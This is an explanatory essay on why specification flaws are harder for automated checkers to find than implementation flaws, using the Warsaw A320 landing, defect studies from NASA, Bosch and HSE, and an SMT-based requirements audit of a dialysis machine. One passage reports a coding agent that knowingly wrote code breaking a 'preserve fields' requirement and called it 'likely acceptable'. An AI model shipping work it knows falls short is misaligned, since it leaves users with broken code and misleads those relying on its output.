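# Can automated oversight catch specification flaws as well as implementation flaws?

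## What separates a specification flaw from an implementation flaw?

A specification states what a software system must do, and engineers judge a program or a design against it. An implementation flaw is a point where the program departs from its specification. A specification flaw is a fault that remains even when the program meets its specification exactly, because the specification is wrong, leaves something out or rests on a false belief about the system's surroundings. Automated oversight, in which machines check software, designs or AI behaviour, has to deal with both. It includes static analysers (tools that examine code without running it), formal verifiers (tools that prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input) and language models that review code or grade the work of other models. Many of these tools compare a program with a specification, so it is obvious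 how they could find implementation flaws but much less obvious how they could find specification flaws.

Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has no items to be out of order. A formal verifier would be correct to pass this program. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether formal specifications match the plain-language requests behind them, explains that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Once that requirement is added, the same program fails verification.

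Michael Jackson wrote in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that there is good reason to think most failures of computer-based systems have causes other than a program failing to satisfy a formal specification. This is the judgement of a software engineer with long experience of requirements, and he gave no count of failures to support it.

### Requirements, assumptions and the formula

The exact form of the distinction comes from *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), which Jackson wrote with the computer scientist Pamela Zave. In Zave's own summary of the paper, the environment is, for requirements, "not the most important thing--it is the only thing". A requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running: the lift comes when a passenger presses the button. The computer has no direct contact with most of that world. It can switch a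 motor on or off and read a sensor, and the specification, S, may mention only such things, the events and states that the computer shares with its surroundings. Domain assumptions, W, fill the gap. They are statements about the surroundings that the engineers take to be true whatever the computer does, such as how far the lift car coasts after the motor stops. The three fit together like this:

W, S ⊢ R

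The sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, where he writes E for W, preferred this to a plain "if W and S, then R", because the plain conditional would itself be one more claim about the world. If the argument needs some further fact about lifts, that fact belongs in W, where people can look at it. The program, P, has a separate obligation, which is to guarantee S:

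P ⊢ S

Jackson's lift example shows how much depends on W. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. S can therefore simply require the motor to switch off when the sensor comes on, and the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the machinery lets the car coast for 12 inches instead, the same program still meets S, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor.

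The arrangement is meant to divide the labour, so that a programmer who has S needs to know nothing about lifts. Jackson rightly counted this as a merit. It also means that a person or machine working from S alone has no information that could show W to be false.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in heavy rain and hit an embankment. One of the 64 passengers and one of the two pilots died. The details come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

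The aircraft had three means of slowing down on the ground, each with its own conditions. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift. They would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards, would deploy only if both shock absorbers had compressed, regardless of wheel speed. In their normal mode, the wheel brakes worked only after the wheels had spun up. Such locks keep spoilers and reversers from opening fully in flight, and the crew could not override them.

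Air traffic control had warned of windshear, an abrupt change of wind, on the approach. The crew came in about 20 knots too fast, with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, and banked to the right against a crosswind. The right main gear touched down at 15:33:48, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the nose gear touched down three seconds later. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress until 15:33:57, at 1,525 metres. The crew had set the reverser levers to full thrust five seconds earlier, without effect. The systems began to work only when the shock absorber compressed, with 1,275 metres of wet runway left. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots, and the investigators estimated that it needed about 310 metres more to stop.

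In the symbols of the formula, and for reverse thrust alone, the case looks like this:

- R: reverse thrust is available when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: the control system unlocks the reversers when, and only when, the switches on both shock absorbers signal compression.
- W: both switches signal compression when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.

Substituting W into S gives R, so the derivation is valid. As far as anyone found, P ⊢ S also held. The investigators recorded the aircraft as serviceable, and the reversers stayed locked exactly when S required it. The error was in W, which assumes that the switches signal compression if and only if the aircraft is down. The switches never signalled compression while the aircraft was in the air, but for nine seconds the aircraft was down without the switches signalling compression.

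Reasonable people can disagree about whether an aircraft rolling on one main gear and its nose wheel, with its wings still lifting, is "on the runway". Jackson explained that a computer is built so that its own states are never in doubt, whereas ordinary words for the physical world always have borderline cases. Somebody has to replace the ordinary word with a signal, and that replacement can go wrong in W.

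Jackson used the accident as a teaching example, and Axel van Lamsweerde reports his version in *From Worlds to Machines*. In it, the false assumption is that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. This fails when the plane aquaplanes, because the tyres ride on a film of water and do not spin up. The real logic was more complicated. Wheel speed was only an alternative condition for the spoilers and played no part in the lock on the reversers, which was flawed because it relied on weight. The Main Commission thought that aquaplaning had affected the landing roll, probably from its beginning, so the textbook assumption was one of at least two that were false that day.

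A better objection to treating Warsaw as a specification flaw is that the investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. They put design features that limited the use of the brakes second, alongside a gap in the operations manual. A defender of the design could say that W was true of landings within the aircraft's limits, and that the crew had left those limits. But that defence makes the pilots' behaviour part of W. Jackson allows for this in *Problem Analysis and Structure*. A designer may assume that pilots follow instructions, because they nearly always do, provided that another part of the analysis deals with the times when they don't. This A320 had no such provision for its reversers. The Commission recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency use of spoilers and reversers independent of the lock conditions. Allowing this would change S and add a risk, since any override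 makes it easier to open a reverser in the air. The Commission did not recommend bringing the software into line with its specification.

### Where the argument can break

Of the faults possible in the two lines of the formula, only the failure of P to guarantee S is an implementation flaw. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe a coding agent, a language model that works on a code repository by itself, which had to add a function called refine to a Python library for data conversion. The function was supposed to repair fields that had failed to convert "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had converted properly. The agent wrote code that could overwrite the properly converted fields. In its reasoning it called this choice "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and the code failed two of 69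 tests. A reader can find the fault by comparing the code with the task description, without knowing why anyone wanted the library.

S can be too weak, as in the sorting example, where R does not follow from S because a condition was lost when the request was turned into formal text. S can also contradict itself. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, repeat an example that the computer scientist David Harel found in the documents for a chemical plant, where three widely separated passages governed one small piece of behaviour. The first required a message to the operator whenever the system sent the signal HOT. The second required the message when the system sent HOT and the temperature was above 60 degrees. The third required a message on the screen at maximum temperature, "unless no operator is on the site except when T<60deg". When nobody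 is on site and the plant is at its hottest, the first passage requires a message and the third seems to waive it.

Anything follows from contradictory premises, so if W and S contain a contradiction, W, S ⊢ R is true, and the problem shows up only when it turns out that no program can meet S. This is why van Lamsweerde's statement of the formula also requires the specifications, assumptions and domain properties to be consistent with one another.

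Rules that look harmless side by side can also conflict. One of the ways of misunderstanding software that Jackson lists is trying to satisfy two requirements whose combination nobody has thought through. Ladkin and Sieker's example is TCAS II, an airborne collision-avoidance system with some properties that allow it to contribute to a collision.

Van Lamsweerde's example of a false W outside aviation is a car that releases its own handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the handbrake releases with nobody intending to drive away. He remarks that an engineer might well leave air conditioning out of the analysis because it seems unrelated to handbrakes. Other assumptions are written down, so a reviewer can at least challenge them. The problem statement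 for Jackson's package-sorting machine includes the assumption that no package can overtake another in the pipes. The software identifies packages by their place in the queue, so if one does overtake another, the machine's record of where the packages are becomes wrong.

The remaining term is R, the requirements. The lecture slides *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* divide faulty behaviour into cases where a mistaken requirement calls for it and cases where the requirements never mention the situation and something unplanned happens. In Jackson's example of a mistaken intention, the code opens the valve that the specification names, but the plant needed a different one opened. Another of his problems, reprinted by Ladkin and Sieker, can illustrate a missing requirement. A zoo turnstile costs two coins, and the requirement has two parts: no visitor may enter without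 paying, and any visitor who has paid may enter. Without the second part, a turnstile that never opens would satisfy the written requirement.

The locked turnstile resembles the empty list, but it is harder to find. In the sorting case, the original request still contains the word "sort", so comparing the request with the specification can reveal the gap. When the second part of the zoo's requirement is missing, the documents are all consistent with each other, and the only evidence of a fault is outside them, in what the zoo wants or in a queue of angry visitors.

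### Verification, validation and oracles

Verification checks whether the program meets the specification (P ⊢ S). Validation checks whether the specification meets the need, which means establishing that R follows from W and S, that W is true, and that R is what people want. The first is a matter of logic, and a machine can check it if someone has written R, W and S in a formal language. The other two are matters of fact about the world and the people in it.

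Martyn Thomas, who founded the software company Praxis, made a similar distinction in a comment to Ladkin. He wrote that developers should state the claimed properties of a system rigorously and provide evidence that the system has them. Whether those properties are sufficient in the real world is "a different issue", which he assigned to the system's owner, operator or regulator. He wanted sufficient evidence on that question too.

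Every test also needs an oracle, which is the expected output, rule or person that decides whether an observed behaviour is right. An oracle that checks only for increasing order passes the empty list. An oracle that holds the expected answer for one input (1, 2, 3 for the list 3, 1, 2) rejects it, because the person who wrote down the answer was thinking of R. On the A320, a test engineer who took the expected results from S would have passed a reverser that stayed locked while one shock absorber was still extended. The same testing tool can therefore miss a specification flaw or catch it at the first attempt, depending on where its oracle came from.

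### The boundary depends on the level

So far S has been fixed, but real projects have many layers of statements between a human purpose and a line of code, and each layer is a specification for the one beneath it. In the Warsaw case, "Stop the aircraft on the runway" is a requirement on the landing. "Make reverse thrust available once the aircraft is down" is a design decision that helps to implement it. "Unlock the reversers when both shock absorbers have compressed" implements that decision and is also the programmer's specification. Two analysts can therefore agree about every event on the runway and still classify the flaw differently. An analyst who takes the middle statement as the standard will call the shock-absorber rule an implementation flaw, because the rule failed to deliver what that statement required. An analyst who takes the rule itself as the standard will find the code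 sound and report a specification flaw.

Van Lamsweerde describes this layering as a chain of arguments in which specifications entail requirements, those requirements entail higher ones, and assumptions can enter at any link. Jackson says that "machine" and "environment" are relative terms. For the developers of an operating-system kernel, the innermost part of the software that runs a computer, the environment includes all the other programs on the same computer. Developers also don't always settle the layers in order. William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in 1982, using an example about sorting packages, that decisions in the later stages of a project unavoidably alter earlier ones. Ladkin and Sieker accept the argument but note that it gives plausible reasons rather than a proof.

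If every requirement serves some higher purpose, the search for the real one could go on forever. Jackson mocked this prospect by asking whether a zoo that charges for entry to raise revenue should instead sell its land for housing, or whether its owners would be happier on a spiritual retreat. He proposed stopping at the limits of the customer's authority and responsibility. The zoo's admissions manager, for example, is responsible for how visitors get in but has no say over the lions. Ladkin and Sieker propose a firmer stopping point for safety. Analysts can list the physical actions that cause harm before anyone designs the software, without mentioning software, and the resulting safety requirements then stay fixed while the design changes. Ladkin and Sieker concede that this works only if the list of hazards is in some sense complete.

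The same problem affects how studies of automated checkers label faults. Wang and Zhang call the sentence about preserving fields a requirement, but it served as a specification for the agent writing refine, since the tests checked the code against it. If that sentence had poorly described what the library's users needed, the same tests would have passed code that served those users badly, and the result would have counted as a success. A detection rate, the share of real faults that a checker flags, therefore means little until the researchers say which statement they used as the standard and at what level they counted a departure from it as a fault.

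## Where do specification defects arise, and at what stage are they caught?

The evidence comes from development teams' logs of defects found before release and from investigators' reports on later failures. The logs show the stage at which somebody noticed each fault, while the reports usually concern faults that nobody noticed in time. The most detailed studies cover spacecraft, cars and industrial plant, whose makers keep careful records, and they may be a poor guide to ordinary business software.

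### Defects that testing and reviews caught

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993) studied 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Engineers had found all of them during integration and system testing, the late stage when finished components run together. Of these errors, 209 counted as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

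Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused the fault, and what weakness in the project had made that mistake likely. The answers to the first question look like a list of implementation flaws. In 52% of Voyager's safety-related errors and 47% of Galileo's, the required function was present but did not behave as specified. In other cases the program left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or compared a reading with the wrong limit, or exchanged data wrongly with another component.

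The same error can be an implementation flaw under Lutz's first question and a specification flaw under her third. The main human error behind functional faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause, a requirement was missing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and people outside it, often between software developers and systems engineers. Developers lacked documents on how the hardware behaved, and some of their assumptions about it were wrong.

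Lutz's sample probably overrepresents requirements errors. Programmers had presumably removed many coding mistakes in their own tests before integration testing, so the remaining errors would more often be misunderstandings between teams. Her comparison within the sample is more reliable, and it found that safety-related errors tended to stem from inadequate requirements, while the others more often stemmed from design.

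In a review that NASA (2013) described in its magazine *ASK*, the reviewers likewise traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. According to the article, the label "software problem" also needs care because software is usually the only thing that anyone can still change late in a spacecraft's development, so engineers repair hardware problems in code.

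A car project at Bosch provides much finer detail on the earlier stages. About 50 people were developing a voltage converter for a mild hybrid car, and they ended up with around 2,000 system requirements. Langenfeld, Post and Podelski (2016), in *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, classified all 588 defects that the team had reported in its system requirements over four and a half years. Engineers from the relevant field found 509 of them in requirements reviews, with a system tester present. The other 79 were found later, in design, testing or further work on the requirements.

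Langenfeld and colleagues labelled each defect by the quality that was missing, using IEEE 830, a standard that lists the qualities of a good requirements document. They had repair times only for the later group. The hours cover correcting the requirement and everything that depended on it.

| Defect class | Found in reviews | Found later | Share found later | Average repair hours (later group) |
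|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 175 | 30 | 15% | 12 |
| Incomplete | 135 | 19 | 12% | 17 |
| Not modifiable | 72 | 3 | 4% | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 7 | 15% | 11 |
| Not traceable | 35 | 10 | 22% | 4 |
| Not verifiable | 29 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Inconsistent | 22 | 9 | 29% | 29 |
| Not ranked | 0 | 1 | – | 3 |
| All | 509 | 79 | 13% | – |

Of the 588 requirements, the 390 that are incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent are the most likely to contain specification flaws. An untraceable requirement makes the document harder to maintain, but a program that satisfies it can still be sound.

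Many of the 390 were clerical. In 34 of the incomplete requirements, the writer had forgotten to say that the requirement applied to only some versions of the product. One described a cooling fan without noting that some converters had no fan. Another 18 were missing a parameter value. In seven incorrect requirements, engineers had entered a plausible value so that they could run a test before the hardware data arrived, and then forgot to replace it. A simple script can find an empty field, but it can't distinguish a plausible guess from a measured value unless somebody has recorded where the number came from. These seven errors resemble the false assumption in the Warsaw accident, and the human reviewers caught all of them.

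Reviewers were worst at catching inconsistencies, missing nine of the 31 known ones. These nine took up about a quarter of all the repair hours in the later group. The longest repair took 86 hours, for a defect involving 16 requirements, spread over several documents, that set interacting conditions on error signals. It surfaced only in system testing. Langenfeld and colleagues recommend automated tools for such cases, particularly model checkers, which search through the possible behaviours that a set of rules allows. Post and Podelski had already published work on tools of this type, so they had a stake in the recommendation. It is still sensible, because the contradiction is in the requirements themselves and a tool can find it without information about cars.

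A formal verifier would not have caught the seven calculation errors that reviewers missed. In each, the requirement itself had a wrong sign or a wrong comparison, such as "less than" where the writer meant "greater than", and the verifier would have checked the program against that faulty requirement.

The stage at which the missed defects came to light is also informative. Langenfeld and colleagues could establish it for 76 of the 79:

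- Later work on the requirements, including some formal analysis, found 18%, and design reviews found 20%.
- Module tests, which exercise one component at a time, found 3%, or two defects.
- System tests found 30%, and tests in a vehicle found 24%.
- Other activities found the remaining 5%.

Module tests normally compare a component with its own specification, so their poor result is unsurprising. More than half of the missed defects appeared only when the whole system was running or the converter was in a car. The average repair took 3.4 hours for defects that engineers found in later work on the requirements, and 22.7 hours for those found in vehicle tests. Delay probably explains part of the difference, since more work has to be redone. But the defects that survive until vehicle testing may also be harder to repair at any stage.

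The comparison between reviews and later stages is weakened because a different analyst labelled the defects from each. In a trial on 16 reports, two people's labels agreed 75% of the time, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). If the second analyst was slightly more inclined to use the label "inconsistent", part of the 29% in the table comes from the labelling. Relabelling three of the nine late inconsistencies would lower that figure to 21%.

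The figure for incomplete requirements needs even more caution. Only 12% of the known ones escaped the reviews, which could be because reviewers were good at noticing omissions or because later checks missed them. The Bosch testers derived their test cases from the system requirements, so a missing requirement produced no test case. The data also stop six months before production, so they exclude any omissions that customers noticed. Langenfeld and colleagues expected that testing had already exposed every critical defect, but the log can't confirm this. They mention an earlier study by Lauesen and Vinter of two much smaller specifications, in which about 60% of the requirements defects concerned unstated demands, compared with 26% at Bosch. The projects may have differed that much, or people may have looked harder for unstated demands in one of them.

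### Faults that reached operation

*Out of control* (2003), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examines incidents caused by failures of industrial control systems. Its analysis is unchanged from the 1995 edition, so the incidents are older than the 2003 date suggests. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 incidents, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

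The 44% figure represents 15 of 34 incidents, so reclassifying one would change it by about three percentage points. HSE's choice of incidents matters more, because it wrote the booklet to raise awareness and used case studies to show that "obvious defects could have been prevented". Looking for incidents that foresight would have prevented will naturally turn up many specification defects, since specification is the stage at which engineers are supposed to foresee problems. The 44% therefore describes the incidents in this booklet and can't be generalised to all control systems.

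O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the book *What Went Wrong?*, opens with HSE's conclusion about inadequate specification and then gives an example. A plant used its water supply for firefighting, and an alarm sounded if the pressure fell so that staff could switch to another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe stayed high, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted it to detect that water was unavailable. They had assumed that the pressure would fall whenever water was unavailable, much as the A320's designers assumed that an aircraft on the ground compresses both shock absorbers.

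There is little evidence on how often incorrect facts about a system's surroundings cause requirements errors. *AutoReq* (2017), a paper on verifying the requirements of control systems, cites an aerospace project in which they caused 49% of the requirements errors, but this is a secondhand figure from a single project. The Bosch classification doesn't provide a comparable figure because its "incorrect" class combines false beliefs about the world with wrong signs and clumsy wording.

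Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, published the most recent of these collections, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, in 2023. It classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and, with hindsight, might have been written differently. Nine in ten were in aerospace, and the rest were medical or commercial. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could find with credible documentation.

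Prokop located the origin of the error in the code or its logic in 58% of the incidents, in stored data in 16%, in unexpected sensor readings in 15% and in commands from operators in 11%. She also made three judgements about each incident, all of which she calls subjective:

- Could extra code have averted the problem? For 22 of the 55, or 40%, her answer was yes.
- Was it a computer-science or programming error in the traditional sense, such as a slip of the keyboard or a conflict between processes running at the same time? Her table marks ten, which is 18%. The paper's abstract gives 16%, but its results section and its conclusions both give 18%.
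- Was it an "unknown-unknown", something the project could not have discovered with reasonable effort? She marked nine, or 16%, and all nine are also among the 22 cases of missing code.

Prokop decided against treating the 40% as the share of missing requirements, because requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors. Her example is the F-22 fighter's first overseas deployment in 2007, when the aircraft's computers crashed as it crossed the international date line. Someone could have written a requirement that calculations must allow for the date line, but an engineer would have had to think of it among thousands of equally specific ones. Prokop asks whether it would have been better to find the error by testing the software under the conditions in which it would fly.

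Missing code can also be an implementation flaw, if a programmer overlooked a requirement that was in the specification. And Prokop's question is hard to apply consistently, because almost any failure looks avoidable with one more check. She answers yes for a 2020 Amazon outage, in which a service ran out of threads, the parallel strands of work that a computer can run. She answers no for Phobos-1, a spacecraft lost in 1988 after its controllers sent it a faulty command that nothing had checked, although code to check commands would also have been extra code.

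The other 82% include six mistaken commands from operators and several cases of wrong data, such as the mix-up of metric and imperial units that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, so we can't assume they were all specification flaws. Prokop observed that the software in all these incidents arguably did exactly what its programmers had told it to. She left the question of why they had given those instructions for later research.

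A collection of incidents also omits every fault that testing removed or that never caused trouble, and it depends on what the people compiling it happened to find. The 55 incidents don't include the Warsaw landing, but they do include the 2012 crash landing of a Tupolev Tu-204, which Prokop attributes to unanticipated landing circumstances combined with features of the design. She marks it as unforeseeable, along with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software responded to a faulty sensor and 346 people died. Many engineers would reply that designers should plan for faulty sensors. If they are right, better analysis of the specification could have caught more of these incidents than the 16% suggests.

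### How analysts disagree

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how much the classification of a defect depends on the analyst. The navigation software converted a number into a format too small to hold it, with no protection against the overflow, and the rocket was destroyed. Prokop's table lists this as a programming error. In 1998, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin called it a requirements error, because the program had been written for Ariane 4 and nobody had carried the limits on that number over into the requirements for Ariane 5. Both descriptions fit the facts, since Prokop's describes the line of code that failed and Ladkin's explains why that line had worked on the older rocket. If Prokop had taken Ladkin's view, her table would have had nine programming errors instead of ten.

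Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*, make the same point with a less famous incident. In October 2002 the right engine of a Boeing 717 shut down a few minutes after take-off from Launceston in Australia. Both redundant channels of the engine's electronic controller had failed, so the controller cut power to a fuel valve. On one channel, unused memory that should have held ones had flipped to zeros and failed its self-check. On the other, solder joints had cracked. The crew landed safely on the remaining engine.

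One analyst could say that the requirements failed to anticipate flipped bits, another that the design violated a general requirement to withstand them, and a third that the contents of unused memory are a matter for detailed design, where nobody should expect a requirement. None of these explanations accounts for the solder joints. Both channels used the same resistor packs, and temperature changes stressed the joints of both in the same way, so correcting the memory would have left that weakness in place. The manufacturer, the regulator and the operator responded with new inspections, modified circuit boards and updated software, but none of these measures dealt directly with how the requirements had been written.

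Johnson and Holloway object to the habit of reasoning backwards from an accident, though they do not deny that poor requirements cause accidents. In this reasoning, the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so somebody must have failed to capture a requirement. The same argument fits every accident, so it can't distinguish one cause from another. Accident reports often can't show whether requirements were at fault either. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, found that several reports on spacecraft accidents implicated the software without investigating how it had been developed.

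Surveys of bug reports vary just as widely. Johnson and Holloway compare two. Otto Vinter analysed more than 1,000 reports from seven projects on embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) and attributed 24% to requirements. Boris Beizer had looked at more than 16,000 reports from major projects funded by the US government and attributed only 8% to requirements. Johnson and Holloway doubt that the US government was three times better at writing requirements. They attribute the gap to the classification schemes, since Vinter used nine top-level categories and Beizer used several dozen. An analyst with only nine categories is likely to file under "requirements" some reports that a finer scheme would place elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require classifying the same reports under both schemes.

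Of the requirements bugs Vinter classified, 48% were misunderstandings, usually disagreements over how to interpret a requirement. Another 27% were changed requirements, and 19% were missing constraints. A tool that compares the documents with the code might notice that a requirement allows two readings, or that the code still follows an old version of it, but it has much less to compare when a constraint is missing.

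The share attributed to requirements is 8% and 24% in the bug surveys and 44% in HSE's incidents. The share could rise this way if testing removes implementation flaws more efficiently than specification flaws, leaving specification flaws as a larger proportion of those that remain. The handful of defects that Bosch's module tests found is consistent with that explanation. But hindsight would also produce a rise, since people examine an accident far more closely than a routine bug report, and they already know the outcome. To separate the two effects, a project would need to follow both types of flaw through the same stages and have analysts label them without knowing which had caused harm.

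### The figure of 90 per cent

Ladkin's article on Ariane 5 gives a much larger number, saying it was no surprise that the cause was a requirements error because "over 90% of safety-critical systems failures are requirements errors". He cited a study "that has become folklore" from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the Voyager and Galileo missions, and added "as well as Knight-Leveson, I believe", evidently from memory. Johnson and Holloway quote the passage and later use a similar claim about 90% of accidents as an example of a sweeping generalisation.

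Ladkin did not name the JPL study, but he probably meant Lutz's, which came from JPL, appeared five years earlier and concerned safety and requirements. That study could not support his claim, because it covered errors that engineers had caught in testing rather than failures in service. The errors came from two spacecraft, and missing requirements accounted for "nearly half" of one group of safety-related errors.

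The reference to Knight and Leveson also doesn't show what share of real accidents began in the requirements. In their experiment, programmers working separately each wrote a program from the same specification, so that the researchers could see whether the programs failed independently. Prokop cites an analysis of that experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, which found that the programs failed together more often than expected by chance. This is a good reason to doubt that extra versions of a program provide much protection.

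More modest figures also change as people repeat them. Johnson and Holloway, who wrote their paper to encourage caution about such statistics, report that HSE attributed 40% of its incidents to requirements, 26% to hardware failures, 17% to system use, 11% to software bugs and 6% to maintenance. FMLink's account of the same HSE publication puts the first figure at 44%, and its other categories are stages of a project, with none for hardware. The nine categories in Johnson and Holloway's version of Vinter's survey add up to 103%.

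The belief is older than the studies people now cite for it. Leveson wrote in 1986 that most accidents involving software came from errors in the requirements specification, seven years before Lutz published her counts and nine years before the first edition of HSE's booklet. "Most" may be right for accidents, though HSE's figure of 44% is less than half, even in a sample that favoured failures of foresight.

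## What can a checker learn from a specification and a program alone?

A checker that receives only a specification and a program must give the same verdict whenever both are the same, however it works inside. Suppose Jackson's lift controller is installed in two buildings, one where the car coasts 8 inches, as the engineers assumed, and one where worn machinery lets it coast 12. The specification is sound for the first building and flawed for the second, but the checker receives the same specification and program for both, so it must be wrong about one of the buildings.

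People's wishes can differ in the same way. The controller stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which office workers will hardly notice but a laboratory that wheels delicate instruments out of the lift might find unacceptable. S and P do not record who will use the lift.

Better reasoning can't solve this problem, because the inputs don't contain the necessary facts. Guessing at random doesn't help either. A checker that flags this specification with probability p does so in both buildings, so over the pair its detection rate and false alarm rate are both p.

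### What a language model can guess

A language model has information beyond the specification and the program, because its training text describes many lifts, aircraft and hospitals. For example, it may warn that a fixed stopping point does not allow for wear in the lift machinery.

Such knowledge helps a checker with typical systems but can mislead it about unusual ones. Suppose that 2% of the lifts with this specification have worn machinery. A checker that knows only that figure will be right most often if it calls the specification sound for every lift. It will then be right 98% of the time but miss every lift for which the specification is flawed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes the same tendency in models that translate requirements into logic, which default to the reading most common in their training data when a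 sentence is ambiguous.

A model might well flag the A320's reverser lock as a flaw today, since accounts of the Warsaw accident are easy to find. Before that accident in 1993, it would have had to infer how unevenly an aircraft can settle on its wheels in a crosswind.

The argument also applies only to verdicts. A checker that has no information about how far the lift car coasts can still ask, and a good question may be more useful than a guess, but someone then has to measure the distance on the lift itself.

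### Faults that are visible in the text

Some specification flaws are in S itself and don't depend on the world, so the argument doesn't apply to them. One way to look for these flaws is with an SMT solver, which takes a set of conditions on numbers and true-or-false values and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Hall and Eiers use such a solver to run four queries about requirements. Most of their requirements have the form "if p, then q", where p is a trigger and q is the required response. C is the set of background facts about the system, such as that flow rates are never negative, and M is C together with all the requirements.

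The consistency query checks whether any state of the system satisfies M. Take three requirements: the pump always runs, the valve is open whenever the pump runs, and the valve is always closed. Any two can hold together, but not all three. The solver reports that no state satisfies them and lists the conflicting requirements, which is useful when they are spread over several documents.

A requirement is vacuous if its trigger can never occur, so the second query checks whether C and p can both be true. If C includes the fact that flow rates are never negative, the requirement "if the flow rate falls below zero, stop the pump" is vacuous, and a program with no code for this case satisfies it. The query can't determine which of the two statements is wrong. If fluid can run backwards through the machine, the requirement may be essential and the background fact false.

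The violatability query tests whether C and p can hold while q fails. Given the same background fact, no program could violate the requirement "the flow rate must never be negative", so the requirement provides no protection.

To find redundant requirements, the solver removes one requirement and checks whether the others already enforce it. If one requirement is to sound an alarm above 40°C and another is to sound the same alarm above 42°C, the second is redundant. The repetition may be harmless, or the writer may have meant the machine to do something more drastic at 42°C.

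### The audit of a dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers built these queries into VERIMED, a system in which a language model first translates plain-language requirements into logic. They tried it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood outside the body. The translated set was consistent, none of its 39 conditional requirements was vacuous, and all 64 were violatable. The solver flagged two as redundant.

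One of these two requires the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the line returning blood to the patient falls below a lower limit. Another requires this pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit at all times, so logically it can never fall low enough to trigger the alarm. An engineer would probably read the second requirement as a description of normal operation and the first as the response when normal operation fails, and would strongly object to deleting the first. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for a person to review the requirements, not as proof of a defect.

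The other flagged requirement makes the dialysis fluid bypass the filter if its conductivity leaves the permitted range. It is redundant because another requirement limits the conductivity "parameter" to between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. The solver did not flag the specification's matching pair of requirements for temperature. Perhaps the translation distinguished the temperature the operator sets from the temperature the machine measures, but used a single variable for both kinds of conductivity. If so, the redundancy came from the translation.

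Hall and Eiers also tested how well VERIMED detects faults. They wrote a faulty version of each requirement, with a changed threshold, a weakened trigger or a wrong action, and substituted these versions one at a time. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults. However, all 64 faulty sets passed the consistency query, and every detection came from comparing the faulty requirement with the original. Developers with a wrong requirement don't have the right one to compare it with. The 98% detection rate therefore shows that the translation preserves differences in meaning. The test did not include the other three queries, so it is unknown how many of the faults they would have exposed.

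One of the faulty requirements shows why consistency is a weak test. The original required the machine to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm if the fluid fell below 33°C, and the faulty version required the opposite. Elsewhere the specification requires the filter to be separated from the fluid whenever the temperature leaves its permitted range, so the altered requirements contradicted each other for cold fluid. The query missed this because it needs only one state that satisfies every requirement, and fluid at 37°C triggers neither rule. A stricter query that checks whether each trigger can occur while all the requirements hold should reveal the contradiction. It would still miss a wrong threshold that contradicts no other requirement, and at Bosch incorrect and incomplete requirements far outnumbered inconsistent ones.

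VERIMED instead looks for ambiguity by having the language model translate each requirement five times, with enough randomness for the translations to vary. The solver then checks whether any state satisfies one translation but not another. For the dialysis machine, 12 of the 64 requirements produced conflicting translations. Two of them set the air-detection limit, the volume of air in the blood at which the machine must react. The limit was 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", so the limit at exactly 200 was unclear. The solver returned this flow rate as an example, and the model reworded the requirements so that 200 belonged to the lower range.

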